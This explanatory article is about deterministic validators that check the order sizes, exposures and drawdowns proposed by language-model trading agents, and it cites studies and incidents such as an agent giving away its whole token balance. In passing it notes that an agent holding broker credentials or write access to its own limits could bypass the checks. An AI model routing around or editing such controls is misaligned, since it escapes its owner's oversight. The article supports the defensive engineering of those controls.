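# Deterministic limits on the numbers AI models generate: catching extreme order sizes, exposures and drawdowns

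## How a number from a model becomes an action, and where it can be checked

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a language model to read prices, news and the state of an account, and then propose trades. The numbers or choices that the model writes into a proposed action, such as how many shares to buy and at what price, are *model-generated parameters*. Most are sensible, but occasionally one is an *extreme value*, far outside what the task and the account could justify, such as an order for 2,000 shares where 20 would be normal.

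A deterministic validator is ordinary code between the model and the broker. It checks the proposed numbers against fixed rules, accepts or rejects the action, and always returns the same result for the same inputs. The boundary each rule enforces is called a *limit*. A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit only triggers a warning or a request for human approval. The same kind of check works for any agent that fills in amounts, but trading is the easiest place to study it because quantities, limits and losses are all easy to state in money.

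Retail customers gained access to such agents in 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe*, the US broker Public began rolling out agents on March 31, followed by Robinhood on May 27, the crypto exchange Coinbase on June 11 and SoFi in late June. Hobbyists and startups have also been building agents. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports 215 public code repositories for agents that trade options, 198 of them created in 2026. The count probably overstates serious use, because 129 appeared in the two weeks around one hackathon.

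### An example account

An owner lets an agent trade in an account worth $100,000. An *order* is an instruction to a broker to buy or sell a stated quantity. A market order trades at the going price, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. An order's *notional value* is its quantity multiplied by its price, so an order for 20 shares at $150 has a notional value of $3,000. The agent's orders usually run from $500 to $4,000, and the owner has set a hard cap of $10,000 on any one order. If the model writes 2,000 shares instead of 20, the notional value becomes $300,000, which is three times the account's value and thirty times the cap.

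When an order executes, or "fills", the shares become a *position*. *Exposure* is the total value of open positions that can gain or lose with the market. The owner caps it at $50,000. This second cap can stop an order that looks normal. If the account already holds $48,000 of shares, the validator rejects another $3,000 purchase because it would bring exposure to $51,000. The same purchase would pass if the account held $30,000 of shares.

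*Leverage* is exposure divided by the account's own money. At the exposure cap, leverage is 0.5, so the agent never trades with borrowed funds. Wang and Saxena note that the US rule, Regulation T, limits initial leverage on stock to 2:1, which would allow this account to buy up to $200,000 of shares.

The owner's last rule halts trading when *drawdown*, the account's percentage fall from its highest value so far, reaches 10%. If the high is $100,000, trading halts at $90,000. With exposure at its cap, the positions together would have to lose a fifth of their value to trigger the halt.

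### From text to order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides trading agents into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The number becomes an action in execution, where code turns a decision into a market order under risk constraints.

The model itself produces only text. Developers ask for that text in a fixed format, so a decision to buy arrives as something like this:

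```
{"side": "buy", "symbol": "XYZ", "quantity": 20,
 "order_type": "limit", "limit_price": 150.00}
```

Before any order is sent, parsing code turns the characters in the model's output into typed values. It rejects an order with a missing field or a word where a number belongs. The validator then fetches the *account state*: balances, positions, open orders and current prices. It computes the order's notional value, the resulting exposure and the current drawdown, and compares each with its limit. If all three are within their limits, the program that holds the account's credentials sends the order to the broker. The model does not hold those credentials because, with a second route to the broker, it could bypass the validator.

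The broker checks the order before it reaches an exchange, and these checks can differ from what the agent's interface suggests. Wang and Saxena report that Alpaca's official agent interface posts option orders with no confirmation step, yet the brokerage behind it rejects uncovered options at every permission level. Uncovered options are sold without an offsetting position, so losses can far exceed the price received. Once an order is filled, the agent can't undo it and can only sell what it bought at whatever price the market then offers.

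*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a working version of this path, a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which trades simulated money at live market prices. The agent's chat model has no tool for placing orders, but it can add proposals to a queue for a person to approve or reject. Other orders start from strategy files, which hold rules such as "buy $8,000 when the price is below $205". A program with no model in it compares these rules with live quotes every 15 to 60 minutes and sends the order on automatically if the operator has authorised this for the rule. Orders from both routes pass through one gate, which caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day.

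With the strategy files, there is a delay between the model writing a number and the system acting on it. AllPath's model can revise a rule overnight. Code then runs integrity checks to confirm that the file has not changed since the model drafted the revision, that the version number has risen, and that the agent's permissions are unchanged. None of these checks tests the size of the dollar amount. The amount is checked against a limit only when the rule fires, perhaps weeks later, based on the state of the account that day.

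### What each safeguard reads

Developers put four other safeguards around such agents, and it is easy to mistake one of them for a validator.

| Safeguard | What it reads | How the model can affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing separately; the model takes it in with the rest of its input | Completely, since the model's own output is the verdict |
| Schema | Names, types and sometimes ranges of the output fields | Only by choosing other values of the right form |
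| Validator | The parsed fields and the account state | Only through the values it proposes, if the account state comes from elsewhere |
| Learned classifier or AI judge | The proposed action, often with the model's explanation | Through any text or number that reaches the detector |
| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen shows | Through its explanation and any figure it supplies |

An instruction such as "never place an order above $10,000" makes a bad order less likely but doesn't guarantee that orders will stay under the limit. The model processes it alongside news articles and tool results, any of which can lead to a larger order. Most broker interfaces for agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools that puts each tool's description and results directly in the model's input. Wang and Saxena therefore grade safeguards by whether code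 outside the model enforces them or they depend on the model.

A schema fixes the form of the output. If it requires a whole number, 20 and 2,000 both pass. Developers can add a maximum to the field, which covers a small part of what a validator checks. But a schema has no access to prices or positions, so a maximum of 500 shares allows $5,000 of a $10 stock and $250,000 of a $500 stock.

A learned classifier is a detector that learns from data, not from a hand-written rule, how to separate acceptable from unacceptable. An AI judge is a language model that decides whether another model's proposed action is acceptable. Both can take account of circumstances that no rule mentions. The drawback is that the evidence they use may include the proposing model's own words.

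People can judge whether a trade makes sense, which arithmetic checks cannot do, but they depend on the information the screen shows them. AllPath's approval cards show the price at which the rule fired, the live price, the change between the two, an estimated number of shares and whether the market is open. Zhang and Li added similar labels after mishaps; an earlier display showed the time an order was submitted as the time it was filled, and the operator misunderstood the situation for 17 hours. Options trades are even harder to check because, as Wang and Saxena point out, a price chart cannot confirm a claim that implied volatility (the size of future price swings that an option's price implies) is at its 80th percentile. The agent itself usually receives such a figure ready-made from a tool. Approval can also mean something much weaker than reviewing each order. At Public, the customer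 approves an agent before it goes live.

Zhang and Li argue that deterministic gates are the only verifiers that cannot be persuaded. That is right as long as the model does not supply the figures the gate relies on. Suppose the agent proposes a market order for 2,000 shares of a stock that trades at $150, but states the price as $1.50. A validator that uses the stated price computes $3,000 and lets through a purchase of $300,000. One that takes the price from a market feed rejects it. A real check at the broker tastytrade also relies too heavily on the agent. Each order needs a token from a trial run, but the same agent requests the token and redeems it within 60 seconds. According to Wang and Saxena, this confirms only that two calls from one agent are consistent.

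Some platforms now offer validators as a product feature. Coinbase lets users set capital limits and trade-size caps for an agent, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*. Of the 26 systems in Wang and Saxena's sample, 22 can place orders, and only 10 of those enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. Seventeen of the 26 can execute with no mandatory human step. The sample includes every broker interface the two researchers found, the better-known open-source projects, and nine lesser-known ones chosen for variety of design, so the proportions do not carry over to agents in general. The researchers also based their grades on public material, so they may have missed checks that brokers run but do not document.

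### The market access rule

Pre-trade checks are older than language models. US brokers have had to run them since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the market access rule. The SEC was mainly worried about "naked" access. Brokers were letting customers trade under the broker's exchange identifier, and sometimes the orders went straight to the exchange without being checked.

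The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20. If the fault went unnoticed for two minutes, the algorithm could put 120,000 orders worth $720 million into the market. Each order would average $6,000, so the example account's $10,000 order cap would pass orders of that size every time. The exposure cap would stop the ninth order if the account started with no positions and the validator counted orders sent but not yet filled.

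The SEC requires a broker to measure exposure by orders entered, because waiting for executions takes too long in a fast market. The broker may discount open orders if a sound model shows that few of them will execute. The release also gives the example of a customer with a $1,000,000 credit limit who trades on five markets. The broker may set a $200,000 limit on each market, but it may not raise one limit because another is unused. More generally, a check that reads only part of the account state has to be set as if the rest of the account were at its maximum exposure.

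The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order goes out:

- reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker itself;
- reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters, one by one or over a short period;
- reject orders that appear to be duplicates;
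- block orders that break a regulatory requirement applying before entry, or that involve securities the customer may not trade.

Price and size need separate checks. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but mistakenly enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders have a notional value of $4,000, so a cap on notional value would not catch the error. Comparing the entered price with the quoted price would.

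The SEC concluded that effective controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis". It also required the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of them, since a customer who could adjust the settings would be policing itself. The rule's one exception allows a customer that is itself a registered broker to perform certain regulatory checks that it can do better. An agent with write access to its own limits would likewise be policing itself.

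The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds. The broker must review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that the controls comply. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, examines these controls. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists firms' failings, including thresholds that made no sense for the firm's business and checks for erroneous orders that left out whole order types. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a Bloomberg conference on AI in finance that "the supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

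Those duties fall on the broker. They protect the broker's solvency and the market, but do much less to protect the owner of the example account. The broker's credit threshold would probably block a $300,000 order, but it might well allow a $60,000 order because the customer has the money, even though that is fifteen times the largest usual order. Finder reviewed the disclosures of five platforms that offer agents and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. In June 2026 seven members of Congress asked the SEC how it planned to police trading by agents.

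The owner therefore needs limits tighter than the broker's. The $10,000 cap corresponds to the SEC rule's size parameter and the $50,000 cap to its capital threshold, both scaled to one account. The drawdown halt has no counterpart in the rule. It most closely resembles the exchange circuit breaker, which stops trading across a market after a steep fall. Zhang and Li name circuit breakers and the SEC rule as the source of AllPath's deterministic checks.

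## How models come to produce extreme numbers

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong values are among the most common errors agents make when they call tools. The simplest defence is a *range check*, which compares a value with a fixed minimum or maximum. It catches only errors large enough to push the value past a limit, and how often that happens depends on the cause of the error. The table applies each cause to an intended order of $3,000 in the example account, where no single order may exceed $10,000.

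| Cause | Usual size of the error | What the $3,000 order becomes | Does the $10,000 cap block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | About 1% | $3,033 | No |
| Wrong currency | The exchange rate, about 7 for yuan and dollars | $21,000 | Yes |
| Wrong metric unit or shifted decimal | 10, 100 or 1,000 times | $30,000 to $3 million, or $300 to $3 | Only if too large |
| Share price recalled from memory | From a fifth to 400 times in one test | About $600 to $1.2 million | Only if too large |
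| Whole balance used in place of a part | Balance divided by the intended amount | $100,000 if the account is all cash | Yes |
| Overconfident bet | No fixed size | Up to $200,000 with borrowed money | Only above $10,000 |

### Units and decimal places

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of unit errors. Atta-Duncan generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers and rewrote many of them without changing the quantities, for example by turning 0.5 into 1/2 or 2 metres into 200 centimetres. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both versions. Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% of 1,000 problems right in the original units but only 69.9% when the same problems gave their lengths or volumes in a smaller unit. Of its 301 wrong answers on the rewritten problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by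 100 and 99 by 1,000.

The paper does not break these errors down by direction, but most were probably too large. In the paper's example, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the problem asks for the total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered 3,630 metres, a hundred times the correct 36.3. Failing to convert a smaller unit to a larger one always makes the answer too large. Atta-Duncan finds the errors consistent with missed conversions, but notes that what happened inside the model can't be determined from the outputs.

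Two of the four problem types produced 253 of the 265 errors, and problems that added two volumes produced none. The other four systems answered at least 97% of the converted problems correctly. Mistral's 30% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often models generally confuse units. The sizes of the errors are more informative, because metric units differ by powers of ten and confusing them is very unlikely to produce a small error.

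Some shifted decimals make a number too small. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a small model that had to report company accounts in units of 10,000 yuan. It gave retained earnings as 7,599.19 when the correct figure was 75,991.92. A maximum cannot catch these errors. Misreading price units can also shrink an order. London shares trade in pence, so an agent that reads a quote of 250 as pounds would buy a hundredth of the shares it should.

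Other mix-ups produce errors by less regular factors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent had to set a budget of 20,000 yuan through a tool that takes dollars. The right entry was $2,857.14, so entering 20,000 unconverted would have made the budget seven times too large. The agent corrected its entry to the converted amount before moving on. *EVM-QuestBench* (2026), a test of blockchain transactions, includes an instruction to transfer 15% of a balance of BNB, a cryptocurrency. Weaker models sent 15 BNB, which would be five times too much if the wallet held 20 BNB and a tenth of the right amount if it held 1,000. The transaction goes through without an error message.

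Models also tend to miss unit errors when they reason. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' written working and let the models continue. The models often rechecked their steps after a plain mathematical error, but they were more likely to carry a wrong unit conversion through to the answer without comment. Wrong conversions lowered accuracy by about 9% on average, though this figure is uncertain because many of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer.

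### Arithmetic slips

Errors in multiplication are usually much smaller. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four digits. The models had to write the product straight away, without a calculator. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers missed the true product by an average of 1.1%.

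An average that low means few of the wrong answers can be extreme. An answer ten times too large has a relative error of 9, so if the mean is 0.011, at most 0.011 ÷ 9 of the wrong answers, or about one in 800, can be that far off. Qwen3.5-2B gave roughly 7,400 wrong answers, so at most about nine could have been ten times too large. The paper gives this average for only one model. The weaker models may have made larger errors, since Gemma 4 E2B got fewer than 1% of the largest problems right.

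Individual digits were often only slightly wrong too. In the two highest columns of the product, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen2.5 family, the larger models' wrong answers were more often off by exactly a multiple of ten, up to 100. Bolton and colleagues connect the small errors to earlier evidence that models represent a number's rough magnitude partly separately from its exact digits. An error would then change some digits but leave the magnitude about right. In the carpenter's problem, however, every digit was correct and the magnitude was wrong by a factor of 100.

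This is why a range check can catch a hundredfold error but almost never a 1% slip. A 1.1% slip turns a $3,000 order into one for $3,033. The $33 difference is small, but the order looks as normal as the correct one, and a cap low enough to reject it would also reject many good orders. A hundredfold error gives $300,000, which nothing in the account could justify. The size of the original order also matters, since a tenfold error on a $500 order gives only $5,000, which may pass the check. To find a 1% slip, code would have to repeat the calculation from the same inputs, in which case it may as well do the calculation in the first place.

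Some arithmetic errors are large, though. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many errors were missed or unnecessary carries, which change a digit by one. In others, the model misaligned the numbers. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006, more than eight times as much. Some models also produced runaway answers, which had at least 50% more digits than the correct one and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

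The way models take in text seems to contribute to the misalignment. GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when no digits were left over. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to split numbers in a similar way, most often shifted a number by three places, which makes the answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand if the extra digits stay in it.

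All the models got worse as the numbers grew longer, and most had a noticeable error rate by 20 digits. Stock orders rarely need more than six or seven digits, but blockchain transactions do because they usually state amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit. *Intent2Tx* (2026), a test of turning plain requests into Ethereum transactions, includes a swap for at least 153.71 million tokens, and the reference answer for that swap contains a 28-digit integer. The paper lists errors in numerical precision among the models' typical mistakes.

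### Newer models and models with tools

Atta-Duncan and Bolton et al. both tested small or open models without tools. Atta-Duncan turned reasoning off for every system except one, where it was set to low. Current trading agents usually have stronger models and can run code, and both help.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports how much a calculator helps GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, multiply. On the harder of two problem sets, the model used the calculator for 97% of problems and got 99% right. When the researchers limited calculator use to 20% of problems, accuracy fell to 30%. In the test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result. A copying error can be any size, so the final number in the order still needs checking even when the model uses a calculator.

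Reasoning before answering also helps. *StockBench* (2025), a simulated trading test, found that agents using "thinking" models miscalculated share quantities less often but broke the required output format more often. Format errors are safer because the parser stops a malformed order.

There is less evidence on unit conversion inside tool calls. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading models of the time, none of them reasoning models. When a request gave a value in one unit and the tool required another, such as pounds and kilograms, accuracy was significantly lower than when no conversion was needed. Accuracy fell furthest when the user left out a required value, because the models tended to make one up instead of withholding the call. A trading agent that did this would be inventing a quantity.

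*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) gives a more recent example from physics. It describes a system that uses Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, to read curves from published papers and convert them to a standard form. In an early version, both the model and the surrounding code could do conversions. One paper plotted the square of a quantity, so the square root could be taken twice or not at all. Either mistake produced an error of about eight powers of ten, even though the model had read the curve correctly. The researchers then had the model return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity, and only the code converted them. The result for that paper came within about 10% of the reference. They also made the code check whether the values were plausible for the named quantity, which prevented a millionfold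 error in another case.

Strong models can be good at conversion. When Fable 5 worked as an agent that wrote and ran its own conversion code, 79.4% of its curves had at least nine-tenths of their points within a factor of two of the reference, against 43.3% for the fixed procedure. The two methods differed in many other ways, so conversion explains only part of the gap. The huge errors arose because it was unclear whether the model or the code was responsible for the conversion. The same confusion can occur in trading. A US stock option contract normally covers 100 shares, so an agent that wants options on 500 shares needs five contracts. If the agent sends the number 500 for the order code to divide by 100, but the code treats it as the number of contracts, the order is for 500 contracts.

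A good record is also weak evidence that an extreme value won't appear. When Yuan and Ramanathan repeated the fixed procedure with Fable 5 on the same 100 papers, the measured error for about half the papers changed by less than 7% between two runs. For a few, it changed by a factor of up to ten million after the procedure switched to a different way of reading the paper.

### Wrong prices and forgotten balances

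An agent can calculate correctly and still place an extreme order if it starts from a wrong fact. *FinVeriQA* (2026) reports a test in which Mistral-7B, an old and small model, was asked for the current share prices of ten companies from memory. Its answers were off by 210% on average, and none was within 5%. When the input included live quotes, it got all ten right.

To buy $3,000 of a stock, an agent divides $3,000 by the share price. Mistral-7B gave Tesla's share price as $1.00 when it was $407.43. An agent using that price would order 3,000 shares, worth about $1.2 million. The model also gave the share price of Google's parent company as $1,630 instead of $322.88, which would lead to an order for one share instead of nine. The $10,000 cap would stop the Tesla order, provided the validator used a market price rather than the model's.

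Misreading a balance can be just as costly. Nik Pash built an agent called Lobstar Wilde and gave it a crypto wallet with $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token to give to people who begged for money online. On February 22, 2026, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent him all of its tokens.

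In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the loss to a chain of ordinary faults, though he first suspected an attack. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. The agent's software normally saves important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. From them it picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterward, and mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought.

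Accounts of the amount differ. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 and reports that the recipient sold the tokens for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The agent's own apology, which ForkLog reproduces, mentions a quarter of a million dollars. It also gives the intended gift as "four dollars", which is a unit error because the request was for 4 SOL.

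A cap on the dollar value of any single transfer would have stopped this one. The usual gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so the owner could have set the cap at $1,000. Code would have multiplied the 52 million tokens by the market price, calculated a value about 450 times the cap, and blocked the transfer. Even at the $40,000 the recipient received, the transfer was 40 times the cap. Checking the wallet's balance would not have stopped the transfer, because the wallet held enough tokens.

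Pash's lesson is to check the balance before and after a transaction. This would have exposed the mistake, but if the agent has to remember to do it, another crash could erase that memory too. Code that enforces a transfer cap doesn't depend on the agent's memory. According to SolanaFloor, Pash had also argued that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives rather than tell it what not to do. A cap in code is compatible with that approach because nobody has to tell the agent about it.

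### Overconfident bets

An order can also be extreme because the model's forecast is overconfident. The quantity then follows from the model's reasoning, with no error in units or arithmetic.

Suppose a trade either doubles the money staked on it or loses it all. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, stakes a fraction *f* = 2*p* − 1 of the account, where *p* is the probability of winning. If *p* is 55%, the stake is 10% of the example account, or $10,000. If the model estimates *p* at 90%, the stake is $80,000. When the true probability is still 55%, each bet multiplies the account by an average of (1 + *f*)<sup>0.55</sup> × (1 − *f*)<sup>0.45</sup> over many such bets. The account gains about 0.5% per bet with the smaller stake and loses about 33% per bet with the larger one. These figures exaggerate the danger because most real trades do not risk the whole stake, but they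 illustrate how an error in a probability can become a much larger error in an order.

Models give limited help in correcting for this. In *FinVeriQA*'s calculation test, Mistral-7B gave a number for every problem and was wrong on 71% of them. Newer models give a better indication of their own reliability. Yuan and Ramanathan found that higher stated confidence generally went with more accurate results, but they warn against treating it as a probability of success, which is how the Kelly rule would use it. The $10,000 cap would block the $80,000 order whether or not the forecast was right.

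## Checking a single value, step by step

A validator can enforce a cap on notional value with a single comparison, but only after code has turned the model's text into numbers and established what those numbers count. A sound validator runs its checks in a fixed order because each one relies on those before it. For example, if the quantity is still text, Python evaluates `"20" * 3` as `"202020"`, so the code has to check the type before it multiplies.

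The example order needs three more fields so that every check can run: the unit of the quantity, the currency, and the intended total spend.

```
{"side": "buy", "symbol": "XYZ", "quantity": 20,
 "unit": "shares", "limit_price": 150.00,
 "currency": "USD", "amount": 3000.00}
```

The pseudocode below handles buy orders with a limit price. The validator rejects the order and stops if the condition after `require` is not true or if a step crashes.

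```
MAX_ORDER = 10000    # dollars
MAX_GAP   = 0.05     # a fraction: 0.05 means 5%
MAX_AGE   = 5        # seconds

check(text):
  1  order = strict_parse(text)
     q, p, a = order.quantity, order.limit_price, order.amount
  2  require q is a whole number, and p and a are numbers
  3  require p and a are finite
  4  require q > 0 and p > 0 and a > 0
  5  require order.unit == "shares"
     require order.currency == trading_currency(order.symbol)
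  6  require q * p <= MAX_ORDER
  7  require abs(q * p - a) <= 0.01
  8  quote = latest_quote(order.symbol)
     require quote.price is finite and quote.price > 0
     require 0 <= quote.age <= MAX_AGE
     require abs(p - quote.price) / quote.price <= MAX_GAP
     accept
```

The 5% and the 5 seconds are placeholders. A market order has no price, so the validator would fetch the quote first and use it in step 6. The checks on exposure and drawdown come after step 8.

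The table follows the order through the code, with XYZ quoted at $150.40. Each faulty version in the last column passes all the earlier steps.

| Step | The order above | A faulty version that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | One complete object with every field | The reply breaks off after the quantity |
| 2. Type | 20 is a whole number | The quantity is "20 shares" |
| 3. Finite | $150 and $3,000 are ordinary numbers | The price is 1e999, which Python reads as infinity |
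| 4. Sign | All three numbers are positive | The quantity is −20 |
| 5. Unit | Shares and dollars, as expected | The currency is yuan |
| 6. Range | 20 × $150 = $3,000, under the cap | 2,000 shares at $150, or $300,000 |
| 7. Agreement | $3,000 matches the stated amount | 60 shares at $150, with the amount still $3,000 |
| 8. Market price | 0.3% below the quote | 2,000 shares at $1.50, with the amount $3,000 |

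If a field appears twice, Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value without an error, according to its manual, *json*. An order with a quantity of 20 and then a second quantity of 2,000 becomes an order for 2,000. If the validator keeps one value and the broker's software keeps the other, the broker executes an order that nobody checked. Developers can make the parser reject repeated fields, and the program should also build the outgoing order from the values it has checked instead of forwarding the model's text. Long whole numbers can lose digits if they are stored as ordinary floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, too few for a 28-digit token amount. Python's parser keeps whole numbers exact, and it can be set to read prices as exact decimals.

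Step 5 is the weakest of the eight because it checks only the label, so an amount in yuan labeled "USD" passes. The label is still useful because it lets code, rather than the model, do the conversion.

Step 7 catches some errors that are too small to exceed the cap. An order for 60 shares costs $9,000, which the cap allows, but it doesn't match the stated amount of $3,000. The comparison is only useful if the two numbers come from separate sources. If the model calculates the amount by multiplying its own wrong quantity by the price, it will state $9,000 and the two fields will match. The check is much stronger if the amount comes from the owner's request, but then code could divide $3,000 by the price to get the quantity without using the model.

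In *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten leading models in a simulated Chinese stock market, each order must contain either a number of shares or a target weight, but not both. The target weight is the fraction of the account that the position should make up. Allowing only one field rules out contradictions, but it also means that mistakes can't be found by comparing the two. A weight does have a natural range to check against, from 0 to 1 in an account that doesn't borrow. That check catches a model that writes 20 for 20%, but not one that writes 1 for 1%, which would put the whole account into one stock.

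Only step 8 compares the model's price with one from the market. Without it, an order based on a wrong price recalled from memory could pass, because its numbers would all be positive, under the cap and consistent with each other. The market quote has to be recent as well as independent. The price in the model's input may be minutes old by the time the order reaches the validator, and a feed that has stopped updating may keep returning its last price.

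### What a schema can enforce while the model writes

Some of this work can happen before the validator receives anything. Developers can attach a schema to a request so that the model can only produce output of the right form. *Structured outputs*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how this works for Claude models. The software compiles the schema into a grammar that restricts what the model can write next, so a field for a whole number cannot contain a word.

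OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a schema can enforce a range. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* listed support for minimum and maximum values, and for requiring a number to be a multiple of another. One of its examples restricts a temperature to between −130 and 130. These limits don't work on fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for a particular task. A request that uses them there fails with an error instead of running without the limits.

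As of October 2026, Anthropic's service did not support numeric limits in schemas and returned an error if a schema contained one. Most of the company's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description, as in `{maximum: 500}`, where it is only an instruction that the model might ignore. Some helpers then enforce the limit by checking the reply against the original schema, but a TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas does not. Whether a maximum is enforced therefore depends on which helper the developer uses.

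Developers can partly work around this because Anthropic supports lists of permitted numbers, as well as patterns for text. For example, a text field for quantity that accepts only one or two digits cannot hold 2,000.

A limit that applies while the model writes also has a drawback, because it may change a wrong number instead of exposing it. Suppose the schema has a maximum of 500 shares and the model has started to write 2,000. After "200", another zero would break the limit, so the model might have to stop there. The result is a valid order for 200 shares, which is ten times too large. The $10,000 cap would still block it at $30,000, but nobody would know that the model had started to write 2,000. A validator that rejects the original order preserves that evidence. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues designed their simulator to log invalid orders and never silently correct them.

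Required fields can also cause trouble. OpenAI's schemas must mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each. If the order format has a price field, the model must fill it even for a market order. Unless developers allow an explicit empty value, `null`, the schema pushes the model to invent a price. OpenAI warns more generally that a model may make up content to fit a schema when the input doesn't suit it, and that outputs in the right form can still contain mistakes.

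Both companies say that a reply may still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit partway through, so the validator needs its own parsing and type checks.

A schema can't enforce other rules, such as the exposure cap, because they depend on the account state. Even a schema rebuilt before every request could set the wrong maximum. With $2,000 of room under the exposure cap, the maximum for XYZ would be 13 shares, but the right maximum depends on the price of the stock, which the model may choose in the same reply, and another order could fill before this one goes out. A JSON schema also can't require that quantity times price equals the amount.

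Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, makes the same distinction for a system in which a model designs trading strategies. A schema can ensure that a reply has the right structure and types, but it cannot establish whether a step refers to something the model has added to the plan. OpenAI's schemas can express fixed ranges, however, so Gencay overstates the limits of schemas in saying that they cannot check a parameter's permitted range.

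### Returning errors to the model

In Gencay's system, the model builds a strategy through a series of tool calls but doesn't place orders. One call, for example, adds a measure of price momentum over 252 trading days. After each call, code checks that the named measure exists, that its parameters are allowed and that any reference points to an earlier part of the plan. If a check fails, the code returns a structured error, and the model can correct the call before it goes on.

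In an earlier setup, the model wrote each proposal as one block of JSON and received no such error messages while writing it. The system rejected all 60 of its proposals for invalid names or parameters. With a check on every call, 99 of 100 proposals from GPT-4.1 were valid, as were 80 of 100 from Claude Sonnet 5. Of Claude's 20 failures, 16 gave two measures the same role and four were empty plans. None failed because of a number outside its permitted range.

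The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but validation may not explain all of it. The tools also came with a catalogue of the exact parameters each measure accepts, which would have helped even if no code had checked the calls. Gencay names both as causes, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Valid proposals were not necessarily good strategies, since none from either search passed Gencay's performance tests.

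A trading agent also needs a limit on retries. Zhu and colleagues let a model retry up to three times after an order breaks the format or a trading constraint. If every retry fails, the agent makes no trade that day.

### When the check itself is wrong

A validator that checks every order can still let extreme values through if its comparison is faulty. One cause is *NaN* ("not a number"), a value that floating-point arithmetic produces when a calculation has no meaningful answer. Some datasets also use NaN to mark missing data. If a price history has a gap, its average can therefore be NaN, and so can a quantity calculated from that average.

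As CMU SEI's *NUM07-J. Do not attempt comparisons with NaN* explains, every comparison with NaN is false, except for "is not equal to". The institute, part of Carnegie Mellon University, publishes rules for writing secure code. The consequence for a validator depends on which way round the programmer wrote the test:

```
if q * p > 10000: reject          # NaN passes, and so does -300000
require 0 < q * p <= 10000        # both fail
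```

The first line tests whether the order is too large, and the second tests whether it is acceptable. Both tests return false for NaN, so the first lets the order through and the second makes the validator reject it. The pseudocode above uses `require` throughout for this reason.

A NaN that passes one check can also disable later ones. CMU SEI's *NUM08-J. Check floating-point inputs for exceptional values* gives the example of a bank deposit. The code tests whether the deposit is too large, NaN passes the test, and the account balance becomes NaN, along with every figure calculated from it. The rule rates the severity of such mistakes as low for software in general, but it could be much higher in a trading agent. If the validator adds a NaN order to its running total of exposure, the total becomes NaN. A test of whether exposure is above $50,000 is then false for every later order, so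 the cap blocks nothing until someone resets the total.

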